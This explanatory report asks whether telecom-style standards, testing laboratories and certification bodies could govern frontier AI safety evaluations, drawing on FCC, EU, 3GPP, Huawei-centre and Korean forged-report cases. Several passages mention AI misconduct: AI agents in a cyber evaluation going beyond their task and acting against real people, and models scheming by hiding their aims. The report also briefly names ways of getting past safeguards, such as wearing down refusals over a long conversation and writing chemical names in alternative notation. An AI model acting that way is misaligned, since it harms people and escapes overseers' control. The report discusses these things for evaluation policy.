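# Can telecom-style standards and certification bodies govern frontier AI safety evaluations?

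## What do standards, certification and frontier safety evaluations each do?

Standards and certification let a buyer or government rely on a product without testing it themselves. Experts agree on a written requirement, a laboratory tests a sample of the product against it, and an independent body issues a certificate. Much of telecommunications works this way. In the United States, for example, a device with a radio transmitter needs a certificate from a private body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved (Carnahan and Phelps, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, 2018).

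Frontier safety evaluations, a much newer practice, test general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They measure, for example, whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or how easily a user can get around its protections. Developers, government institutes and a few independent organisations run them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that evaluators have no technical standards for frontier capability tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Meanwhile, some standards bodies with a telecom background, most visibly in Korea, have started writing AI standards and testing AI systems. Words such as "test" and "third party" don't always mean the same thing in telecom standards and certification as they do in frontier evaluation.

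### From a requirement to a certificate

A standard is a document that gives rules or characteristics for repeated use, approved by a recognised body after its members reach consensus. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Carnahan and Phelps, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use a water pipe to illustrate two kinds of standard. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel no matter how well it would perform. They recommend performance standards where possible because these leave more room for innovation. They also warn against standards that cover too little. For example, a standard for only the cord of a coffee pot doesn't ensure that the pot is safe, because the heating element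 may still be dangerous.

Most of the other terms come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC is its electrotechnical counterpart. Conformity assessment is their umbrella term for showing that something meets specified requirements. The "something" can be a product, but also a process, an organisation, a person or a set of data. The activities that matter here are:

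- Testing: determining a characteristic by following a procedure, such as measuring how much power a radio emits.
- Inspection: examining an object and deciding whether it conforms, sometimes by professional judgement.
- Audit: gathering information and evaluating it objectively to see how far an object, often an organisation's way of working, meets the requirements.
- Certification: an independent party's statement that the object meets the requirements.
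- Accreditation: an independent party's statement that a laboratory, inspection body or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of work.

A laboratory's test report therefore provides a measurement, not a certificate. Someone must then review the evidence and decide whether it demonstrates conformity before anyone can issue a statement of conformity. ISO/IEC add that this statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

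The maker can also issue the statement itself through a supplier's declaration, in which it takes responsibility for the claim that its product conforms. Carnahan and Phelps associate declarations with products whose failure would do little harm, or with markets that have suitable penalties and ways to remove bad products. Calling this "self-certification" is misleading, and Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, advises against the term to avoid confusion with the work of certification bodies.

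ISO/IEC define independence fairly strictly. If a company hires a consultant and controls the work, the result still counts as the company's own assessment. A customer who audits a supplier is a "second party" because the customer has an interest as a user. Regulators who enforce product law on the public's behalf are in the same category. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in the object being assessed.

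The American National Standards Institute, in ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, describes the links between these organisations as a "chain of trust". Each kind of organisation has its own rulebook in the ISO/IEC 17000 series:

| Organisation | Its part in the chain | Standard for its own competence |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Writes the requirement and often the test method | Outside the chain |
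| Testing laboratory | Tests samples and reports the data | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Product certifier | Reviews the evidence and certifies the product | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certifier | Audits and certifies an organisation's processes | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Accreditation body | Assesses laboratories and certifiers | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Regulator or buyer | Relies on the certificate | None in this series |

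The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, shows how a government can use the chain while keeping some control itself. The agency recognises private laboratories to assess products for workplaces. According to Carnahan and Phelps, these laboratories must comply with ISO/IEC 17025, ISO/IEC 17065 and the agency's own supplementary policies, and the agency keeps auditing them after recognising them.

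Accreditation bodies, which nobody accredits, declare their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011 and undergo peer evaluation by other accreditation bodies. The Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) has run the international recognition arrangement since 1 January 2026, when it replaced two older organisations, one for laboratories and one for certification. The arrangement is meant to let exporters avoid paying for the same test twice when one country accepts another's accreditation.

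Certifiers also repeat some of the checks after issuing a certificate, a practice called "surveillance". For example, they may buy a certified product in a shop and test it again. If the product no longer conforms, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

A product certificate concerns the product, while a management-system certificate concerns how an organisation runs its processes and is not a finding about any particular thing it makes. BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* lists what a management-system certificate demonstrates: the system conforms to specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's own stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented.

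Certifiers distinguish between certifying a company's management system and certifying its products, even on food packaging. *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, bars a certified food company from putting the certification mark on a can of tomatoes or a milk bottle. The company may print a written statement there, as long as it refers to the management system and not to the product. The same distinction applies to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. A company can hold that certificate without anyone having tested whether its latest model helps people build weapons.

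### What a frontier safety evaluation is

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, designs its evaluations to measure capabilities that may pose risks. These evaluations fall into three broad types, often combined in one exercise.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's researchers gave seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, a simulated corporate network to attack in 32 steps. Performance rose log-linearly with computing power, so each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. Evaluators care so much about elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing power they use to draw out a model's best performance) because a weak attempt makes a capable model look safe.

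The simulation is easier than a real attack in some ways. The AI Security Institute notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The simulations are also becoming too easy for the best models. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos has since completed all of them, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

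Such tests produce measurements that hold under particular conditions, rather than a pass or a fail. For one set of shorter cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. That figure applies to similar tasks, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per task. The institute capped the budget to make results comparable over time, and says that the cap understates what frontier models can do. The estimate doesn't establish whether 16 minutes is an acceptable level.

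A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model hold up when testers behave like attackers. The Frontier Model Forum describes testers wearing down a model's refusals over a long conversation, or writing the names of chemical compounds in an alternative notation that the protections may not catch. The UK institute's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included a safeguard test alongside its cyber capability tests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

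The remaining type of evaluation tests how a model tends to behave when nobody is trying to misuse it. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, looks for scheming, which roughly means a model pursuing aims that it hides from its users or developers. Others examine what models do with ambiguous instructions. A capability score cannot show these tendencies, because a model that is skilled at hacking may never do it unasked, and one with modest skills may use them where it shouldn't. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the aftermath.

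These tests inform decisions about training, release and protections. In the two-stage process that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. If it has, the developer has to add protections, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Crossing the threshold is therefore not a failure in the way that an overheating phone battery is. Governments also use the findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists policy decisions and day-to-day work with AI companies and national security partners among the uses.

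In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, most frontier evaluation is testing without certification. The UK's AI Security Institute made the same distinction in its first year of work. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as "safe", though they could provide a snapshot of its capabilities and vulnerabilities. The institute wanted to move closer to a defined requirement by deciding in advance which results would put a model above a given threshold.

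"Third party" is also used more loosely in AI. The Frontier Model Forum counts outside experts who design tests for a developer's internal use as third-party assessors. If the developer controls their work, ISO/IEC would call it first-party assessment, the same category as the developer testing its own model. The Forum acknowledges that it has not yet mapped its terms onto the established ones. A developer's announcement that a model was "third-party tested" may therefore leave unclear who chose the test.

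### Four tasks

"Governing" frontier evaluations can mean several jobs, and an organisation may be good at one of them and useless at another. It helps to separate four:

1. Setting the test: deciding what to measure, by what method, and which result should trigger a response.
2. Running it: getting access to the model, drawing out its best performance, and scoring the result without causing harm along the way.
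3. Checking the tester: finding out whether the people who ran the test are competent and impartial, and whether their conclusions follow from their data.
4. Acting on the result: releasing the model, restricting it, delaying it or demanding better protections.

The telecom-style chain is designed to split these tasks among different organisations. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and its *Conformity assessment* page directs readers who want a certificate to an external body.

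For AI, the biggest gap in the chain seems to be setting the test, at least to people who work in accreditation. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, argues that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, but that there are no agreed quantities to measure, thresholds (such as how robust a model must be to count as "robust") or reproducible test methods. The paper describes the procedures fairly but understates the gap, because a certifier can't certify anything without a valid test, however good its procedures are.

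Running the test is hard even for a specialist. After the August incident, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design, and by 1 October 2026 it could resume most of its evaluation work. General experience with laboratory accreditation would not have led to these fixes, though an accreditor could reasonably ask whether a laboratory had them.

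Accreditation examines whether an organisation is competent to do a type of work. The Frontier Model Forum uses "confirmation" for an outsider's examination of one particular piece of work. The outsider may rerun the developer's test, review whether the method measures what it is supposed to, or check whether the results support the claim that the model is safe. Accreditation does not replace confirmation, because a competent laboratory can still produce a bad test. The Forum says accreditation standards for frontier assessors are at an early stage.

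Acting on the result requires authority, which technical skill does not confer. A telecom regulator can refuse a product that lacks a certificate, whereas under AI developers' own safety frameworks, the developer decides whether to go ahead. An outside tester may not even be able to run the tests. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get access to test the two companies' new models. For Anthropic, it was the second such refusal within a month.

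## How did telecom build its system of testing and certification?

American telephone companies once decided what equipment could connect to their lines as freely as AI developers now decide whether to release their models. Almost every telephone came from Western Electric, a manufacturer in AT&T's Bell System. Customers were banned from attaching anything else and could lose their service if they did. The modern system of published criteria, independent laboratories and certificates grew out of a dispute over that ban.

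### The end of the network owner's veto

The dispute concerned the Carterfone, a cradle that connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. A radio operator placed the telephone handset on it, and a circuit switched on the transmitter whenever the caller spoke. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while the telephone companies told customers that their rules prohibited the device.

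AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone network because it was responsible for the whole. It said that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the makers of such equipment would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rejected both arguments. It found that the telephone companies had not shown that harmless devices interfered with their work, and that it was unreasonable to ban harmless devices along with harmful ones. The companies could still bar equipment that caused actual harm and set reasonable standards for the rest. If the network changed, they could revise the standards, and owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

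Someone then had to decide which devices were harmful. AT&T's first answer was a "protective device" between the customer's equipment and the line. According to History of Computer Communications, an online history, customers would pay for its installation and then a monthly rent, which added to the cost of buying from a competitor. In June 1972, the FCC and state regulators opened a joint proceeding on the conditions for connecting customers' own equipment. Later that decade, the FCC adopted the rules known as Part 68.

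Under Part 68, a manufacturer could show that a product met published technical criteria and register it. Telephone companies then had to let customers connect it. The FCC looked back on these rules in FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000), which lists the four harms that the criteria were meant to prevent:

- electrical hazards to telephone company staff
- damage to the company's equipment
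- malfunctions in its billing equipment
- worse service for people who were not on the call.

The list does not include the telephone's quality. A crackly phone that bothered only its owner could pass, because the FCC left quality to consumer law and the market. This let the FCC avoid many arguments about what a telephone ought to do.

The FCC wrote the criteria itself. In the 1970s, few people outside the telephone companies understood how equipment and the network affected each other, and no private standards body or laboratory seemed to have the expertise. The FCC therefore based the criteria largely on the companies' internal standards. The companies lost their veto, but their engineers had already done much of the work of developing the criteria.

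Part 68 mainly bound the telephone companies, so manufacturers didn't strictly have to comply with it. But customers had no right to connect unregistered equipment, which made it hard to sell, and US customs officers stopped it at the border.

The weakness of this arrangement was that its rules were slow to change. Changing a federal regulation requires formal notice and comment, and Part 68 sometimes fell behind the technology despite frequent revisions. The FCC used waivers to allow some new products onto the network, including equipment for DSL internet connections, while it worked on permanent rules. It acknowledged that even the waivers could delay new products.

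In December 2000 the FCC removed most of the technical criteria from its regulations. The government had by then set these criteria for more than two decades, and competing manufacturers, private laboratories and standards bodies had grown up around them, so the industry already had the expertise to take over. Standards bodies accredited by the American National Standards Institute now write the criteria, and an industry council publishes them, as the FCC explained in a 2026 statement. Manufacturers can either obtain a certificate from a private body or issue a supplier's declaration based on testing, according to a later FCC summary.

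### Private certifiers with limited powers

The FCC also has to approve radio equipment, which can interfere with other people's signals. In *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Process* (1999), the FCC created Telecommunication Certification Bodies, private organisations that could approve products in its place. The agency hoped to shorten manufacturers' waits and free its own staff for enforcement. The new bodies would also let the United States carry out trade agreements under which foreign organisations could approve equipment for the American market.

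A manufacturer sends one of these certifiers an application with test results. The certifier can do the testing itself, pay a subcontractor, or review data from another laboratory or the manufacturer, but it must make sure the data are reliable. The test normally covers one unmodified sample. If the product complies, the certifier issues a grant and sends a copy to the FCC's database. It must also carry out surveillance once the product is on the market.

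Certifiers initially needed accreditation both as product certifiers and as testing laboratories, under the predecessors of ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17025. Manufacturers could not become certifiers, because the rulebook barred certifiers from designing or supplying the type of product they certified. The FCC did not cap fees and expected competition to keep the service quick and affordable. Certifiers may not waive a rule, punish a violation, or approve equipment when the rules don't exist or don't clearly apply, because the FCC kept those powers. A manufacturer that disagrees with a certifier's decision can ask the FCC to review it.

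When the FCC introduced the first private certifiers in 2000, it was receiving about 6,000 applications a year. By the time it issued *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2015), private certifiers were approving more than 98% of the radio equipment that needed certification. The 2015 rules required every laboratory that tested such equipment to be accredited.

Private certifiers now issue all certification grants, but the government still gets involved when the technology is new. According to the FCC (2026), certifiers must obtain guidance from its engineers before they approve products on a list of new and evolving technologies. The wait for guidance can last several months. The same document reports 1,202 list items processed and about 3,369 applications reviewed in 2025, but doesn't reconcile the two totals. Government involvement is an exception in telecom's mostly private process,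 but it could easily become the normal route for frontier models, which are new almost by definition.

### Europe's move to self-declaration

The European Union went further with Directive 1999/5/EC, which let most manufacturers assess their own telecom equipment from April 2000. Manufacturers had generally needed type approval from an official or appointed body before selling it. Under self-assessment, they prepare technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product.

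The directive requires equipment to be safe, to cause no unacceptable electromagnetic disturbance, and to use the radio spectrum effectively. Harmonised standards turn these broad requirements into limits and test methods. A manufacturer that follows the relevant standard is presumed to have met the legal requirement.

Directive 2014/53/EU, which replaced the earlier law in June 2016, keeps this approach but lets manufacturers rely on their own assessment of the radio spectrum requirement only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. If no such standard exists, or a manufacturer has departed from it, an independent "notified body" must examine the design or the manufacturer's quality system. Like the FCC, the EU thus allows a routine procedure when a suitable test exists and brings in another expert when none does.

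The same phone can therefore need a third-party certificate in the United States but only a supplier's declaration in Europe. The FCC also uses declarations. In 1998 it estimated that a recent move towards self-approval would halve the applications it received. It kept certification for a core group of equipment because of the high risk of non-compliance, possible interference with safety services, and limits on people's exposure to radio waves. European authorities rely more on checking products after they reach the market, and can order manufacturers to withdraw them.

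Phones work well in both the United States and Europe, which suggests that a shared specification and penalties for ignoring it matter more than the certificate. But the comparison is imperfect because manufacturers often sell the same model in both markets, so European customers may benefit from tests that American rules or mobile operators required.

### Accepting another country's tests

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country agrees to accept test reports, and sometimes certificates, from bodies in another. The two countries can have different rules. A European laboratory tests a radio for sale in the United States against the FCC's requirements, and the agreement gives the FCC a reason to accept the results. The FCC's 1998 decision on private certifiers also implemented an agreement with the European Community and another among members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation.

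These agreements are trade bargains as well as technical arrangements, because each side expects the other to accept its laboratories. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) explains that the agency relaxed this reciprocity in 2014 by recognising accredited laboratories in countries without an agreement. According to the FCC, more than three quarters of testing later took place in such countries. In 2024, laboratories in the United States tested only 3.6% of devices that received an FCC identifier, and laboratories in countries with agreements tested another 12.5%.

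On 29 October 2026 the FCC reversed course and voted to bar, from December 2028, laboratories and certifiers in countries that deny equal treatment to American laboratories. The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) quotes the FCC's chair as saying that 82% of electronics were tested in China in 2025. The FCC cited security as well as reciprocity. Many of the affected laboratories had the required accreditation, so technical competence alone was not enough to keep the government's trust.

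### Who writes the specifications

Several bodies write requirements for mobile telecommunications. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes voluntary standards called Recommendations.

3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies that includes Europe's ETSI and Korea's TTA, writes most of the detailed specifications for how phones and mobile networks work and issues them in numbered releases. Once members freeze the features in a release, they normally limit further changes to corrections and put new features into the next one. This gives manufacturers a fixed target to build to while still allowing the technology to develop. AI testers might also want to use this approach.

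ETSI republishes 3GPP specifications under its own numbers and also writes harmonised standards for European law. The ITU can refer to those documents instead of writing its own. For example, it lists an ETSI edition of a 3GPP handset test specification as a reference for its draft Recommendation Q.4073.

3GPP's RAN5 group maintains *NR; User Equipment (UE) conformance specification; Radio transmission and reception* (2017), which contains radio tests for 5G (or "NR") devices, mostly phones. The part covering lower frequencies grew from 288 pages in ETSI's October 2018 edition to 2,095 in its February 2025 edition, although the product category hardly changed.

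### What a conformance test can tell you

ISO/IEC 9646, a standard from the 1990s, provides the basic method for testing communication protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages. It divides testing into narrow objectives called "test purposes", such as checking that a phone confirms when the network has moved it to another cell. A "test case" specifies the starting conditions, the messages to send and the acceptable responses. Running it produces a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

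The inconclusive verdict is useful when, for example, the phone loses its connection before the tester sends the instruction to change cells. The tester has learned nothing about how the phone handles that instruction, so neither a pass nor a fail would be right.

Two products can each pass a long series of tests against a laboratory's simulated network and still fail to work together. A test suite covers only some of the possible sequences of events, and two manufacturers may choose different options that the standard allows or interpret an unclear sentence differently. The industry therefore also runs interoperability tests, which connect real products from different manufacturers. ETSI organises events called Plugtests for this purpose.

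### One phone, from specification to sale

The testing process for a new phone starts well before anyone builds the phone. One 3GPP group sets a radio requirement, and another, RAN5, writes a test case for it. Companies such as Keysight and Rohde & Schwarz then program the test into equipment that imitates a mobile network.

Engineers need to check a test case before anyone uses it to judge a phone, because a programming mistake could fail a good phone or pass a bad one. They run the test case with real phones and compare what happens with the specification. This validation covers only one test case on one piece of test equipment, so an identical test on a competitor's machine needs its own validation.

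Two industry schemes decide which validated tests a phone must pass for certification. North American operators set up PTCRB in 1997. The Global Certification Forum (GCF), whose members include operators and manufacturers, followed in 1999. The required tests depend on the phone's features and radio bands. GCF also requires field trials on live networks, because a simulator can't reproduce everything that happens to a phone on a train or at the edge of a cell.

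Regulatory approval is separate. In the United States, a certifier checks the phone against the FCC's rules on matters such as interference and exposure to radio waves. In Europe, the manufacturer declares that the phone meets the applicable rules. A phone could meet these rules and still switch poorly between cells, which is more a problem for its owner and the operator than for the regulator.

Finally, a mobile operator may run its own acceptance tests to check whether the phone works with the operator's network settings, voice service and emergency calls. It can refuse to sell a model that causes problems. Manufacturers often run several of these stages in parallel, and a problem in one may require them to change the phone and repeat some tests.

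### One measurement in detail

A phone's maximum transmit power is an example of an agreed quantity. Too much power may interfere with other channels or systems, and too little reduces coverage. iTecSpec's *6.2.2 UE Maximum Output Power*, a copy of the 4G test, gives the usual handset category a nominal maximum of 23 dBm with a tolerance of ±2 dB. The measurement must last at least one millisecond. The standard 5G handset category has the same nominal maximum.

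The unit dBm expresses power on a logarithmic scale relative to one milliwatt:

power in milliwatts = 10^(dBm ÷ 10)

So 23 dBm is about 200 milliwatts. An increase of 3 dB roughly doubles the power.

Laboratory equipment has its own errors. 3GPP's *FR1 MUs up to 7.125GHz* (2025), a proposed correction to version 19.0.0 of the 5G test specification, lists the maximum uncertainty for each test. For maximum output power, it is ±0.7 dB at frequencies up to 3 GHz and channel widths up to 40 MHz, so a reading may be up to about 17% above the true power or 15% below it.

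3GPP deals with this by adding a "test tolerance" to the limits. If the tolerance equals the full 0.7 dB, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Power in dBm | Power in milliwatts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal maximum | 23 | 200 |
| Range that the requirement allows | 21 to 25 | 126 to 316 |
| Range of readings that pass | 20.3 to 25.7 | 107 to 372 |

A phone measured at 25.4 dBm passes, even though the underlying limit is 25 dBm, but one measured at 25.9 dBm fails. The wider range protects compliant manufacturers from losing approval because of measurement error, but it also lets some non-compliant phones through. If the equipment reads 0.7 dB too low, a phone that really transmits at 26.4 dBm, or about 437 milliwatts, is measured at 25.7 dBm and just passes. For a test of whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, a regulator might prefer to risk failing a safe model rather than passing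 a dangerous one.

The uncertainty grows in harder conditions, reaching ±1.6 dB for the widest channels above 4.2 GHz. For phones using much higher millimetre-wave frequencies, iTecSpec's *F.1 Acceptable uncertainty of Test System (normative)* gives values of around ±5 dB, so the reading could be wrong by a factor of three. A test can be standardised without being very precise, as long as everyone knows how imprecise it is.

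Agreeing on these figures takes negotiation. Keysight proposed the 2025 correction, which extended many of the values to frequencies up to 7.125 GHz. Rohde & Schwarz asked for more time to evaluate some of them, so these stayed in square brackets. The draft also describes some earlier values above 6 GHz as working assumptions from a single equipment maker, to be revisited when others had done their own analysis. ETSI's *5G; NR; Derivation of test tolerances and measurement uncertainty* (2025), a separate technical report, explains how to work out such numbers. Engineers needed this negotiation and guidance to decide how far a laboratory's measurements could be off, even though they had been measuring radio power for generations before 5G.

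### Four conditions behind the system

Telecom certification depends on measuring an agreed quantity. If two laboratories disagree about a phone's transmit power, they can look for the cause because they use the same unit and procedure. Part 68 made certification easier because it covered only a few harms to the network. If the FCC had tried to certify that a telephone was "good" or "beneficial", its laboratories would have had much more trouble agreeing.

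Certification also depends on a stable product. A certifier can test one phone and approve millions because the factory makes them to the same design. Some later changes need new approval, which the FCC lets certifiers grant whether they or another certifier approved the original equipment. Software updates already make customers' phones differ somewhat from the tested sample. An AI developer can change a model's behaviour without making a new physical product.

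Buyers create much of the pressure to comply. A few large mobile operators control access to many customers, and a phone that works poorly on their networks can cost them money by disrupting service or generating complaints. They therefore have good reason to demand GCF or PTCRB certification even when the law doesn't require it. Part 68 worked partly through similar pressure, since few people wanted to buy a telephone they weren't allowed to connect. This pressure mostly disappears when customers want a product badly enough to accept it without a certificate.

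The last condition is a regulator that can withdraw approval. In 1998 the FCC concluded that the integrity of private certification would depend on the FCC's ability to enforce the rules. Under its 2012 rules, a certifier could cancel its own grant only during an initial period, after which only the FCC could revoke it. Enforcement takes continuing work as well as legal power. In 2026 the FCC told its engineers to revise the April 2022 procedures for checking products already on the market, partly to clarify whether certifiers had to sample 5% of their grants within the same calendar year.

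## How has telecom certification coped with security threats and dishonest laboratories?

Security is harder to test than radio power. A phone normally transmits at the same power whether or not anyone is measuring it, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed, and a supplier or laboratory may profit from hiding a problem. Frontier safety evaluations are more like security tests than radio tests, because some users try hard to get around a model's protections and its developer benefits from a reassuring result.

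To address security threats, British specialists spent a decade examining one supplier's software, and the mobile industry wrote a common security test for all suppliers. Regulators in Korea and the United States also found that some of the test reports they relied on were false.

### Reading one supplier's code

The Chinese manufacturer Huawei supplied equipment for many parts of Britain's telecom networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement between the company and the UK government. Its specialists searched Huawei's products for weaknesses, and Huawei gave them source code.

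According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the centre had only 39 staff at the end of 2020, who generally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They wrote 30 reports that year: 24 on single products, five on operators' installations that combined several products, and one on software quality.

Huawei indirectly owned the centre, so under ISO/IEC's definitions it was hardly a third party. The government tried to make up for this by controlling the work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, approved the yearly programme, and its chief executive chaired the Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. For 2020 they found that the controls had worked, with a few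 lapses, such as Huawei supplying hardware late for six of nine requests. The auditors did not judge the quality of the testing, which the NCSC reviewed itself.

The board insisted that the NCSC alone should decide which products the centre analysed. Even after ten years, the NCSC did not quite have full control, because a contractual matter limited its choice in practice during 2020.

A more technical difficulty was showing that the source code inspected in Banbury matched the software running in the network. Software tools turn source code into a "binary", the file that runs on the equipment. An inspector learns little from good source code if the operator is running a binary built from different code. Matching a binary to its source code is also hard, because the same code can produce different binaries if the tools or their settings change. The NCSC therefore expected to be able to link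 the source code easily to the deployed product and explain any differences, which the board calls "binary equivalence". In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei achieved this for eight product builds. It promised to do so for all official releases of its network products sold in the UK from that December.

AI evaluators have a similar problem when a developer gives them a model to test before release. They need a way to check that customers will get the same model with the same protections.

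The centre's work made the board less confident over time. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance" of this. The board repeated the warning in 2019 (Li and Soo, *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws rules out Chinese state*) and again in 2020 (Digital Watch, *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*).

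"Limited assurance" reflected poor engineering, which made it hard to vouch for anything Huawei built. It was not a finding that Huawei had spied, and Li and Soo report that the board ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. In 2019, for example, the centre found critical vulnerabilities in fixed-line equipment, which the board attributed to particularly poor code in the parts that handled users' messages. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities and rewrote some of the code, and the centre examined it again.

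Huawei fixed individual flaws much more readily than it changed how it wrote software. In 2020 it dealt with every vulnerability the centre reported, but the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected and still described the defects in the company's software engineering as "serious and systematic".

Some repairs were also slow because the equipment was already in use. Many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system from another company, and in 2018 the Oversight Board and the operators called long-term reliance on it unacceptable. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of these boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life. Many of the remaining 25% required an engineer to visit the site.

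Of the four tasks, running the test went best. The NCSC considered the centre's analysts world-class, and they found real problems. Acting on the result went much worse, because inspectors could report bad engineering for years but could not make the company improve. The government turned to a Telecommunications (Security) Bill that would impose security duties across the industry and give ministers powers over particular vendors.

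By then, the United States had imposed new sanctions on Huawei, and the NCSC feared they would leave it and the centre unable to provide enough assurance about some of the company's products. In July 2020 it advised operators to stop buying those products, and the government announced that Huawei would be out of Britain's 5G networks by 2027. A decade of unusually deep evaluation had given the government a good understanding of Huawei's weaknesses, but the American sanctions forced the decision.

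### A common security test for network equipment

Few governments could staff a centre like the one in Banbury for every supplier. The mobile industry has a cheaper alternative, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which 3GPP leads jointly with the GSMA, an association of mobile operators. It combines an audit of the vendor with a test of the product.

The audit covers how a vendor develops its equipment and maintains it in use. GSMA-appointed auditors compare the vendor's processes with a published list of requirements. When the security company NCC Group (2022) joined the scheme, it was one of only two auditors worldwide. GSMA's *NESAS Audit Guidelines* (2023) apply only to vendors' processes, and separate laboratories test the products.

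For the product test, the vendor first declares that it built the equipment under the processes that the auditors assessed. A laboratory then evaluates this declaration and tests the equipment, as Leadbeater (2023) outlined for the GSMA. Without the declaration, a vendor could show the auditors one process and send the laboratory equipment that another team had built differently.

The laboratory tests equipment against 3GPP's Security Assurance Specifications. One sets general requirements for all network functions, and others cover particular functions, according to GSMA (2022). A typical test checks for open network ports that the equipment's documentation doesn't list. The laboratories need accreditation under the scheme's rules.

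NESAS covers vendors but not operators, so an operator can still configure a well-tested product badly or let an attacker steal an administrator's password. It also covers only equipment that supports functions defined by 3GPP. A fixed list of tests gives little protection against attacks that nobody thought to include.

Huawei's results suggest how much depth the scheme gives up. TelecomTV's *GSMA announces progress on network equipment security assurance scheme* reported that Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had all completed the process audit. Yet in 2021 the British board, which drew on the work of people who read Huawei's code, was still complaining of systematic defects. Both findings could be correct, because a vendor can have the required processes and still write poor software. Since all four vendors completed the audit, it doesn't help an operator choose between them, though it may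 have made each of them more careful.

NESAS is also weak at acting on results. It provides for setting the tests, running them and checking the laboratories, but leaves the response to a bad result to whoever gets to see the report. The laboratory gives its report to the vendor, who decides whether customers may see it. Commsrisk, a trade news site, criticised this arrangement. A large operator can refuse to buy without the report, but a small one may have to take the vendor's word.

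In February 2021 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to prepare a more formal European certification scheme for 5G that would build on NESAS and other industry schemes.

### The forged reports in Korea

Both arrangements assume that testers report their results honestly. Korea learned in 2020 how much its system depended on their honesty.

Korea and the United States have had a mutual recognition arrangement for testing laboratories since May 2005, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Manufacturers could therefore use American test reports to get equipment approved in Korea.

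Many manufacturers submitted reports that appeared to come from the US office of Bay Area Compliance Laboratories, a testing company, but that its Chinese branch had issued. California Insider's *Chinese branch of US company issues fake reports triggering product recalls* says Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT spent six months auditing the company's reports as far back as 2006. In November 2020 the ministry announced that it had found forged reports for almost 1,700 products from 381 companies. A blog post, *South Korea bans 1700 tech products for using forged test reports* (2021), attributes the discovery to a tip-off. If that is right, routine checks had failed to catch the forgeries.

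After hearings, MSIT revoked the approvals of 1,696 products from 378 companies in June 2021, the first time it had cancelled approvals in this way. Daum's *Korea revokes approvals for 1,700 communication equipment, devices* reported that the companies included Huawei and Samsung. The products ranged from Bluetooth speakers to drones and security cameras. According to The Weekend Leader's *S Korea acts against Huawei, Samsung for false equipment records*, the companies had to withdraw the products from distribution and could not get them approved again for a year.

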